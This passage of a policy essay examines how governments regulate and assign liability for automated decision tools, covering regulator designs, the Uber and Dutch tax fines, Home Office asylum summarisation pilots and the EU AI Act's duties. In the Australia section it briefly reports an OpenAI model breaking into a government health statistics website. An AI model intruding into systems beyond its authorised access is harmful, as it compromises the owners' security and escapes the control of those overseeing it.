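The Commission uses software from the American company Palantir to analyse some cases. Neither the tax office nor the benefits service knew whether its data had gone into it. The taskforce's agencies had planned a framework for ethics and human oversight in 2024, but correspondence from 2025 indicates that they found it too difficult to implement and chose an ethics guide instead.

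### Three ways to organise regulators

Governments have tried or considered three designs.

| Design | Expertise | Independence from government | Coverage | Power to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators, each in its own field (UK) | Strong on the field, uneven on AI | Varies by regulator | Gaps between one regulator's remit and the next | From advice to fines |
| A designated AI authority working with rights bodies (EU) | Technical staff in one body, knowledge of rights in others | Required by the AI Act | Mainly listed high-risk uses; no purely rule-based software | Can order changes or withdrawal; fines on public bodies depend on national law |
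| A dedicated overseer of government automation (proposed in the UK and Australia) | Strong on automation, but must learn each field | Depends on who appoints and funds it | Potentially every automated tool, however simple | Audits and investigations; penalties undecided |

In 2020, the UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life (CSPL) advised against creating a new AI regulator. On balance, the evidence it received favoured letting existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. But the committee thought AI was too complicated and changing too fast for each regulator to cope alone, so it also wanted an independent body to advise them all.

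There are good reasons to rely on existing regulators rather than a new AI regulator. A health regulator already knows what makes a care plan dangerous, while a new AI regulator would have to learn to recognise the dangers in care, tax and policing. Existing regulators also have legal powers they can use now.

Many regulators, however, are short of money or skills. When the committee wrote to 49 regulators in 2023, 25 replied, and only three of them had made no changes to their practices for AI. One of the three, the Office of Rail and Road, said it lacked in-house skills and contacts elsewhere in government who could help. Others said that tight budgets limited how quickly they could respond. The government promised £10 million to build up regulators' abilities. Split evenly among the 49, that would be about £204,000 each, enough for perhaps two or three specialists for a year.

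The committee had also wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise regulators, but the government followed this part of the advice less closely. In its reply, the government described the Centre's main job as developing tools that help organisations adopt AI responsibly, and in 2024 it renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The government gave the job of monitoring risks to a team inside the science ministry. Because that ministry wants more AI in government, it is poorly placed to tell a regulator that another ministry should stop using a tool.

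Under the EU's AI Act, each country designates a market surveillance authority, which must act independently, to enforce the rules on high-risk systems. For systems used in policing, migration and justice, that authority must be a data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions of independence. Article 77 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives powers to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions.

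Suppose 30 disabled people complain to an equality commission that a benefits tool keeps rejecting their claims. The commission can demand the documents that the Act requires the vendor and the agency to keep, but must tell the market surveillance authority about the request. If the documents contain no test results for disabled people, the commission may be unable to tell whether the tool discriminates. It can then ask the authority to organise a technical test, and the authority must involve the commission closely. The commission therefore doesn't need its own laboratory, and the engineers who run the test can rely on its knowledge of discrimination law.

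This arrangement looks the most promising of the three, but nobody can yet judge how well it works, because agencies and vendors do not have to produce most of the documents until the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. A tool that only follows rules written by people will remain outside the Act, so the equality commission could not use Article 77 to examine a system like Robodebt. The commission must also wait for the authority to run the test "within a reasonable time", which could mean many months if the authority is short of engineers.

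A dedicated overseer could cover both kinds of tool. Public Law Project (2023), a UK legal charity, proposed one in its response to the government's plans for AI regulation. The charity does not oppose automation and accepts that it can make decisions more accurate. It complained that the government had written its plans with companies in mind and almost ignored public bodies, although the charity had already found more than 40 automated tools in British government. It argued that existing regulators would leave the same gaps as before if they simply applied the new principles. Together with 29 other organisations and individuals, it called for a specialist regulator that could audit public bodies' tools without waiting for a complaint and help people get redress.

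Australia's Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research institute, made a similar proposal on 5 November 2026 in a report called *Computer Says No*. According to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, the Centre made eight recommendations, including compulsory audits, a public register of automated systems and an independent body with power to inspect and investigate them. Three years earlier, the royal commission into Robodebt had asked the government to consider such a body.

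The best argument for an overseer is that it would monitor several agencies at once. If the tax office, the benefits agency and the immigration department all buy the same summary tool, an overseer that finds a fault at one agency can warn the other two the same week. Three separate regulators might each take a year to find it.

The main argument against a new overseer is duplication, since an agency could receive conflicting instructions from the overseer and the data protection regulator. The overseer's independence would also depend on the law that created it. Public Law Project objected in 2023 to a bill that would have let a minister approve or reject some of the data protection regulator's guidance. The bill lapsed before the 2024 election, but a minister could be given the same power over an overseer, or could cut its budget.

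A country with a strong audit office or ombudsman could probably get most of the benefit by enlarging it. These bodies already know how to investigate ministries, but they would need engineers and the power to make an agency pause a tool while they test it.

### Fining a company and fining a ministry

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automated decisions about its drivers. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that Uber's system suspended drivers automatically if customers rated them poorly or it suspected fraud. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The authority found that this process broke Article 22 of the GDPR. The fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and Uber has appealed.

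The same authority has also fined the Dutch state for conduct that did at least as much harm. In December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefit applications. Officials had kept data on applicants' dual nationality that they should have deleted, and had used nationality in a system that automatically marked some applications as risky. In April 2022 it fined the tax administration another €3.7 million for a blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters, many of whom had done nothing wrong.

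The two fines total €6.45 million, less than 1% of Uber's. Part of the difference comes from the law rather than leniency. The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A tax office has no turnover, so its maximum is €20 million. Each country can also decide whether its public bodies can be fined at all.

Fining a public body is an odd punishment, because taxpayers provide the money and the treasury usually receives it. Since June 2022, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has kept fines for the most serious cases in the public sector and relied more on public reprimands and orders, reasoning that a large fine would take money from services people depend on. In 2024 it fined the police in Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing the details of their entire workforce, and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without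 the policy.

The policy is sensible if the ICO uses its other powers often and early. A large department can easily absorb a £750,000 fine, but an order to stop using a tool takes away the savings the department bought it for. In March 2024 the ICO issued an enforcement notice to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, which had fitted GPS tags to people who arrived in the country by irregular routes. The ICO found that the ministry had not properly assessed how intrusive this was. The pilot had ended more than two months earlier, so the order could improve how officials handled the data but could not prevent anyone from being tagged.

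Australia is about to create another regulator aimed at companies. On 10 November 2026, five days after the Centre for Public Integrity's report, the prime minister announced an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on firms (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). The announcement followed the discovery that an OpenAI model had broken into a government health statistics website. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that companies will have to disclose security breaches and accept independent evaluations of their most advanced models. None of the measures in either article concerns the tools that agencies use to make decisions about people. An agency might therefore buy a model that the new regulator's evaluators had tested for hacking ability but that nobody had tested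 on summarising medical files.

### Asylum

Some rules, such as keeping a record of which tool an official used, can be the same in every sector, but others have to fit the decision. A person whose benefit stops by mistake can usually get the money back, but a refugee whom the government has wrongly returned may be in prison or dead before anyone notices the error. Asylum claims also depend heavily on one person's account, often with no other witness, so a summary that drops one sentence can change the result.

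In the UK, Home Office officials decide whether an asylum seeker has a well-founded fear of persecution. They rely on the transcript of the person's interview and on the ministry's notes about conditions in the country the person fled. The Home Office has built a language-model tool for each source. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript, and the ministry planned to start using it in January 2026. Asylum Policy Search answers questions using the country notes, and officials have had it since at least November 2025.

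Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a February 2026 legal opinion by three barristers, collects what the government has disclosed about the pilots.

| | Interview summaries | Country searches |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Accuracy | 9% of summaries were inaccurate | Not measured; 5% of surveyed users were not confident in it |
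| Effect on decisions | None found | None found |
| Test for bias | No effect found, but the pilot was too small to test every characteristic | No effect found by nationality or type of claim |

The 9% is hard to interpret because the published material does not define "inaccurate". A misspelt village name and an omitted account of torture could each count as one error. For the search tool, the Home Office asked officials how they felt about its accuracy, which is a poor substitute for checking its answers because an official who trusts a wrong answer will report being confident.

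The finding that decisions did not get worse appears to rest on the Home Office's comparison of the proportions of claims granted and refused with and without the tools. That comparison can miss errors that cancel each other out. If officials granted 50 of 100 claims in each group, those using the tools could have wrongly refused five refugees and accepted five people who did not qualify, and the proportion granted would still be 50%. The barristers argue that the Home Office should instead have measured whether the tools picked out the facts that mattered in each case.

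The time saved may also be worth less than it seems. Saving 23 minutes on each of 1,000 cases would free about 383 hours, worth about £11,500 at an assumed £30 an hour for an official's time. The barristers cite a press report that each asylum appeal costs around £4,000, so three extra appeals would cancel the saving. At the pilot's error rate, those 1,000 cases would include 90 inaccurate summaries. Faster decisions have other benefits, since the government houses many people while they wait. But when the Home Office evaluated the pilots, it could not say whether the tools were good value for money.

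The government defends the tools by saying that a person still makes every decision. The Home Office states in its evaluation that they "do not, and cannot replace any part of the decision-making process". Officials must review the full interview transcript, and the search tool is designed to make them open the full country note before they decide. For the same reason, the Home Office sees no need to tell asylum seekers that it has used the summary tool.

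The barristers doubt that this works in practice. They ask how the tool saves any time if officials read the whole transcript to check each summary, and warn that officials who do not read it may miss something that could save a person's life. This objection is strong but not conclusive, because an official who has read the transcript might still save 23 minutes by writing the decision from a ready-made outline. The Home Office could help to settle the matter by using its computer logs to compare how long officials keep the transcript open with and without a summary.

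Until it does, officials have a practical difficulty as well as a temptation, because the summaries do not show where in the transcript each statement comes from. The designers left source references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, but some officials said the omission reduced the time they saved.

The barristers conclude that the tools create several legal risks:

- **Inquiry.** The Home Office may not have found out enough about the tools' accuracy, bias and alternatives. Because lives are at stake, the barristers think courts would expect more of it than of most agencies.
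- **Missing evidence.** An official who relies on an incomplete summary may ignore something the law requires them to consider, or decide on a mistaken fact.
- **Fairness.** Asylum seekers should know that officials are using AI on their claims, and should see the summary.
- **Torture and ill-treatment.** Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a rigorous assessment before the state removes someone who may face either. A practice of relying on faulty summaries without proper safeguards would probably not be rigorous enough.
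- **Data protection.** A summary is personal data, so it has to be accurate, and people normally have a right to see it and correct it.
- **Equality.** The ministry has not published its equality assessment, so nobody outside can tell whether it considered the effects on different groups.

The argument about fairness looks the strongest. The person who gave the interview is best placed to notice that the summary is wrong. The ministry promises that officials read everything, but they can read a transcript and still misunderstand it. The arguments about missing evidence depend on whether an official properly considers all the source material. The barristers accept that no such problem arises if the official does.

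The barristers do not argue that officials have handed their decisions to a machine, or that using AI in asylum cases is unlawful in itself. They think the government's AI Playbook, which tells departments how to use AI responsibly, is unlikely to bind the Home Office as a whole. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, commissioned the opinion, and the barristers worked only from public information. A court would see the Home Office's internal tests, which could be better or worse than the published ones.

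The ministry has declined to release much of that information. In July 2025 it refused to publish its data protection and equality assessments, saying the tools were at an early stage. It also withheld the instructions it gives the summary tool, citing cyber security. In February 2026 neither tool was listed in the government's public register of algorithms.

No regulator was known to be examining the tools either. The ICO could investigate the summaries, but would have less scope to investigate the search tool, which mainly handles information about countries rather than individuals. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could look at discrimination. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, whom the barristers want to investigate, could examine both tools, but makes recommendations to the Home Secretary, whose department runs them. The weakness of the British design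 is that three bodies could each examine part of the problem, but none has to examine all of it.

The asylum system most needs a rule that applicants see the summary before the official decides. Each statement in the summary should cite a numbered paragraph of the transcript. Many applicants would need an interpreter or a lawyer to check the summary, though an hour of interpreting costs much less than an appeal. The rule would also delay decisions, because the ministry would have to wait for applicants' corrections.

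The barristers suggest a simpler tool that might avoid the problem. It would index the transcript, for example by listing the three paragraphs in which the applicant describes being tortured. An index can also miss a paragraph, but it directs the official to the applicant's own words. They also suggest using AI only to find claims that are clearly well founded. That would speed up approvals without letting software contribute to a refusal, provided officials do not become more suspicious of everyone the tool leaves out.

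### Policing, tax and health

Police use of facial recognition most needs limits set in advance. A camera in a shopping street scans everyone who passes, and someone wrongly stopped cannot undo the stop by appealing. In *Bridges*, the Welsh case in which the police had not checked their software for bias, the Court of Appeal also found that the force's rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. A legislature or an independent body should decide both before the police use the system, and should require separate results for different ethnic groups.

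Tax authorities that use a tool to choose whom to investigate need, above all, a steady supply of randomly chosen cases for comparison. If inspectors find errors in 300 of 1,000 tax returns selected by the tool and in 280 of 1,000 chosen at random, the tool has hardly helped. The random cases also show whether the tool selects some groups far more often than their errors justify. With such cases, the Dutch tax administration might have discovered years earlier that this was happening to people of certain nationalities.

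Assessors most need the power to override a tool's decision in health and care funding, because two people who give the same answers on a form can need very different help. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the aged care tool put many older Australians in a lower funding class after they asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened, and that assessors could not correct the decision. Clinicians should also check the tool's results regularly, because an override helps only the person being assessed.

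### Regulators that use AI

Regulators use AI too, and a regulator that scores companies to decide which to inspect has much the same problems as a benefits agency that scores claims. In 2024 Michael Karanicolas studied regulators' use of AI for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. That December the Conference recommended that agencies weigh the gains in efficiency and accuracy against risks such as bias, and put oversight in place before relying on such tools.

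The Conference can only advise. The White House budget office's 2025 rules on high-impact AI are mandatory, but agencies do not always follow them. For example, impact assessments are missing at the Internal Revenue Service.

New Zealand has relied on guidance. In February 2025, its government published advice on generative AI that asks public service agencies to keep people accountable for what they produce with AI, to check that output and to be open about using AI. The advice is not law, and it applies to regulators much as it does to other agencies.

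Regulators need at least one extra rule, because a fault in their own tools can hide faults in the tools they oversee. Suppose a data protection regulator receives 10,000 complaints a year and uses a language model to mark 2,000 of them as low priority. If the model tends to pick badly written complaints, it will mark down many from people with little English, including some about the asylum tools. The regulator would see fewer complaints about those tools and might conclude that they were working well. Staff could guard against this by reading 200 of the 2,000 at random each year and publishing how many deserved an investigation. Another body, such as the national audit office, should check that they do.

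## Dividing responsibility among agency, vendor and reviewer

Random checks can reveal that a tool is faulty, but someone then has to correct the fault, explain it and perhaps pay for the harm. The question of who is "responsible" for a wrong decision can therefore be about any of four things:

- the duty to prevent harm, such as testing an update before using it
- the duty to explain what happened to the person affected, a court or a regulator
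- liability to compensate that person for a loss
- blame, which may mean public criticism, discipline or the end of a career.

Responsibility for an automated tool can fall on different parties. In *Bridges*, the police had a duty to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased, but the manufacturer held the details the police needed. After Robodebt, taxpayers funded the compensation, while the anti-corruption commission blamed a former deputy secretary for misleading the Ombudsman.

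### The agency answers for its decisions

A person who loses a benefit can normally challenge the agency's decision even if a vendor's software caused the mistake. The legislature gave the power to the agency, and only the agency can restore the benefit. The New Zealand appeal judges in *Yorston* similarly said that the ministry seemed to be ultimately responsible for its system's accuracy.

Australian government guidance called *Accountability* extends this to tools that only analyse data or recommend a result. It advises agencies to define how the agency or the official stays responsible. It also covers what the official would need, including information about the tool's limits, the ability to override it and a process for testing later changes. These conditions are sensible, but the guidance only asks agencies to "consider" them.

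An agency can be legally responsible for a decision and still be hard to hold to account. *Accountability in AI decision-making* (Jones, 2024) gives the example of a British model that flags requests for Universal Credit advances as possible fraud. Nobody outside the department that uses the model knows which factors lead to a flag. The department must still defend each decision, but a claimant cannot easily argue that a factor was unlawful without knowing what it was.

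A public body held responsible for an unlawful decision often only has to make the decision again. In England, a court that quashes a refusal does not normally award damages merely because the refusal was unlawful. A claimant who was refused benefits may get the missed payments but not the interest on a loan she took out to pay her rent.

### How the EU AI Act splits the duties

The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, here the agency. The provider's duties are in Article 16. Springlex's *Article 16 Obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces the opening of that article, and *Article 16 obligations of providers of high risk AI systems*, on another website, reproduces the end. The deployer's duties are in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on the EU's official site about the Act. For the uses listed in Annex III, both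 sets of duties start to apply in December 2027.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Makes sure the system meets the Act's requirements, manages quality, keeps documentation and registers the system | If a public authority, does not use a system that it finds is missing from the EU database |
| During use | Keeps the logs it controls | Follows the instructions, monitors the system, and checks that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
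| After a fault | Corrects it, and proves compliance if a regulator asks with reasons | Suspends use if following the instructions may create a risk, and tells the vendor and the regulator |

The agency must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months is too short for many benefit appeals. The woman whose medical summary left out a diagnosis, for example, appealed after ten months.

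An agency cannot avoid these duties by having an official approve every result. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, stops applying if an official is meaningfully involved.

An agency can also become the provider itself. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if the agency:

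- puts its own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the modification is substantial if the retailer only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using settings the vendor supplied, because this may change the risk to applicants without changing any code.

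An agency that adjusts the cut-off on a benefits tool would face the same uncertainty. If the vendor assessed cut-offs from 30 to 50, a move from 40 to 45 should leave the vendor as the provider. If it assessed only 40, the agency may take on the provider's duties by making the same change. As Schnurr points out, vendors therefore have some choice in how much of this burden they leave to their customers.

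Changing a tool's purpose raises a similar problem. An agency that builds a program for rejecting claims on top of a general chatbot would become the program's provider. It is less clear whether an agency becomes a provider when its caseworkers use an ordinary office assistant to summarise medical files and then decide the claims themselves. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn many ordinary users into providers. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and both companies have an interest in where the threshold is set. The concern is still fair, because a small council could not write technical documentation for a model it did not build. With a high threshold, though, there might be nobody with a provider's duties for a summary on which someone's income depends.

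An agency that becomes the provider needs information from the original vendor. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) specified that the vendor must supply, where relevant, technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also provided that vendors can be fined under the Act for breaching this duty.

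The vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An agency that ignores such a statement could take on all of a provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out.

The provider must also agree in writing with its own suppliers on the information and help they will give. This works for a company that supplies a model under contract. Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an AI agent calls an outside search service while running. The search company may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system, and it is unclear whether the duty applies to it.

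### Who pays for the harm

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), deals with part of this problem. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

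The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. But a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person shows that a defect is likely. Manufacturers can try to rebut these presumptions. They cannot exclude their liability to the injured person by contract, or reduce it because someone else, such as an official, also made a mistake. They also remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control.

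These rules would help claimants a great deal if they covered lost benefits, but they cover only:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that is not used for work.

According to the EU directive's explanatory recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. A wrongly refused benefit is a pure economic loss, so the directive does not cover it.

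The answer could change if losing the benefit made the person ill. Someone with medically recognised depression could claim for treatment and other losses caused by the illness, but would have to show that the tool was unsafe. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court may doubt that this test fits a program for sorting benefit claims. The deaths that the Robodebt commission heard about show that the harm can be serious.

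The directive does not rule out other claims. The GDPR allows compensation for financial loss and distress when an organisation breaks data protection law. A claimant might do better to argue that the official's approval was a formality and that the agency made an unlawful automated decision. National law may also make the state pay for its officials' mistakes.

In the United States, a claimant can usually recover a benefit on appeal, but damages are much harder to get. The federal government has sovereign immunity, so people can sue it for money only where Congress allows. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits some claims for negligence by federal employees, but excludes claims over policy choices or the negligence of independent contractors.

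An agency could argue that deciding how much to test a tool was a policy choice. That argument would be weaker if a binding rule required a particular test. The claimant would also have to show that a private company would be liable for the same negligence under state law, and many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

States have their own immunity, with exceptions. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court let people wrongly accused of unemployment fraud through an automated system seek damages from the state for violating its constitution.

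Vendors do not automatically share the government's immunity, but they may have a defence if they did what the government lawfully authorised and directed. In *Boyle* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, the US Supreme Court recognised a separate defence for faulty designs. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the vendor warned of any dangers it knew about but the government did not. Lower courts disagree about whether this defence extends beyond military equipment. A vendor that changed a benefits tool without telling the agency would struggle to use either defence.

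### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the phrase "many hands" for the difficulty of holding anyone to account when many people contributed to a computer system. *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems* (Hickok, 2022) applies it to government. Several levels of government may be involved, different companies collect the data, build the model and maintain it, and the result may be too complex for any of them to explain. Purchasing rules can make this worse. Hickok notes that US federal rules exclude source code, algorithms and formulas from one category of data the government receives about software.

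Harm can occur even if everyone acted reasonably. In another of Schnurr's examples, a vendor updates a program that scores the risk to surgical patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. A second vendor's program, which uses those scores to set alarms on the ward, may then work less well because its maker tested it with the old scores. A benefits agency could have the same problem if it fed one company's summaries into another company's fraud-scoring program. According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines would classify such a combination as a single system if its joint output materially influences a decision about someone. That classification would not determine which company should have noticed the fault.

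When control is spread so widely, people tend to blame the person closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an AI tool absorbs the blame for its failure, and this protects the technology.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. News reports blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, partly because other people had given them misleading instruments. They had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

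Elish also gives a case in which the operators were not blamed. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The public heard about them only nearly two years after the first, by which time inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Benefit errors also tend to emerge slowly, so newspapers may well blame the agency or the vendor. Officials are probably at more risk of being blamed inside the agency. A manager who looks into one bad refusal will see the official's name on the file, but may not see that the software changed the week before. Australia's aged care department blamed assessors for wrong results after it had stopped them overriding the tool, so even assessors who entered every answer correctly could not have changed a wrong result.

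One reply is that somebody has to be answerable. If ten people each contributed a little to a mistake, each may tell the claimant that someone else was at fault. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society cannot hold a machine to account in the same way. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying. The rule is at least clear, and it gives the pilot a strong reason to pay attention.

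An agency could get this benefit by naming a senior official for each tool, who should be able to refuse updates, order tests, set staff workloads and switch the tool off. Caseworkers usually cannot do any of these things. The official would have to explain and correct a failure, but would deserve blame only for acting badly. If the official were blamed for every failure, the agency would only have shifted undeserved blame from the caseworker to someone more senior.

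### An update that nobody tested

Suppose that in 2028 an agency in an EU country starts using a newly released machine-learning tool to review disability benefits. The tool scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to still qualify, and recommends ending benefits for anyone who scores below 40.

In March 2029 the vendor raises the cut-off to 45 in an update. The release notes mention "improved consistency" but not the new number. The agency installs the update without testing it.

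A woman who still qualifies scores 43. In February the tool would have recommended keeping her benefit, but in April it recommends ending it. The official sees only the recommendation and has 60 files to finish that day, about seven and a half minutes each. The official approves it, and the woman loses €900 a month. Seven months later, a tribunal restores her benefit and orders the agency to pay the missing €6,300. By then she has paid €400 in interest on a loan.

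She is unlikely to be the only one. If the agency reviews 20,000 people a year and 6% of them score from 40 to 44, the update changes the recommendation for 1,200 people a year. Some of them may no longer qualify, but the agency does not know how many. Running just 50 randomly chosen old files through both versions would have given it about a 95% chance of seeing at least one recommendation change.

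| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed | What it owes | The woman's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | That the cut-off had moved, but perhaps not how many people this would affect | It could have kept the old cut-off, or tested the new one and told the agency | A compliant tool, correction of faults, and whatever notice the contract requires | She can complain to the regulator, but the product liability directive does not cover her lost income or interest |
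| Agency | That it had installed an update, but not what the update did | It could have tested the update, delayed it, shown officials the score or given them more time | A lawful decision, an explanation, the missed payments and a check of similar cases | She can appeal and complain to an ombudsman; she may get the €400 under data protection or national law |
| Official | The recommendation and whatever the official read in the file | The official could have overridden the result, if there was time to find the mistake | Honest and careful work, and a warning to managers if the workload makes that impossible | Normally none against the official personally, because her claim is against the agency |

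The vendor remains the provider under the AI Act. If it did not plan for a higher cut-off in its original assessment and the change affects compliance, it must assess the tool again. If the agency had raised the cut-off itself, it might have become the provider, although the effect on the woman would have been the same.

### Should duties follow information and control?

Responsibility can be divided by giving each duty to whoever has the information and control needed to carry it out. This works well for preventing harm. The vendor knew the cut-off had moved, so it should have stated the old and new numbers. The agency had the old files and could keep using the previous version, so it should have tested the update. The official could read the woman's file, so the agency should have given the official time to read it.

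The principle should cover what each party could have found out with reasonable effort, such as by testing 50 files, as well as what it actually knew. The agency knew little about the update because it did not check. If only actual knowledge counted, the most careless agency would have the fewest duties, much as Canada's questionnaire rewards departments that cannot answer a question.

It should also count only control that a person could really use. The official had the legal power to continue the woman's benefit, but could not read a thick medical file in seven and a half minutes. If a doctor's letter on the first page showed that she still qualified, the official deserves some blame. If the letter was on page 41, most of the blame belongs to the manager who set the workload. An agency that removes the override should bear the official's share of responsibility for the result as well as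 its own.

The AI Act partly follows this principle, since it makes vendors hand over what they know when a customer becomes the provider. It exempts vendors that rule out high-risk use. This is fair to vendors, because a company that sells an office assistant should not have to help every customer turn it into a benefits tool, but it is harder to justify to claimants, because the vendor still has the information. An agency that cannot get the information elsewhere should choose another product.

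The principle is a poor guide to who should explain the decision to the woman or compensate her. She had no information about the update or control over it. If she had to identify the party at fault before she could claim, she might spend more than €400 finding out. She should be able to get both the explanation and the money from the agency, which could then recover a share from the vendor. Similarly, under the product liability directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can pursue the others.

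The drawback is that taxpayers pay for the vendor's mistake if the vendor is bankrupt or the contract limits what it owes. But the agency chose the vendor and could have required it to carry insurance, while the woman had no say in either.
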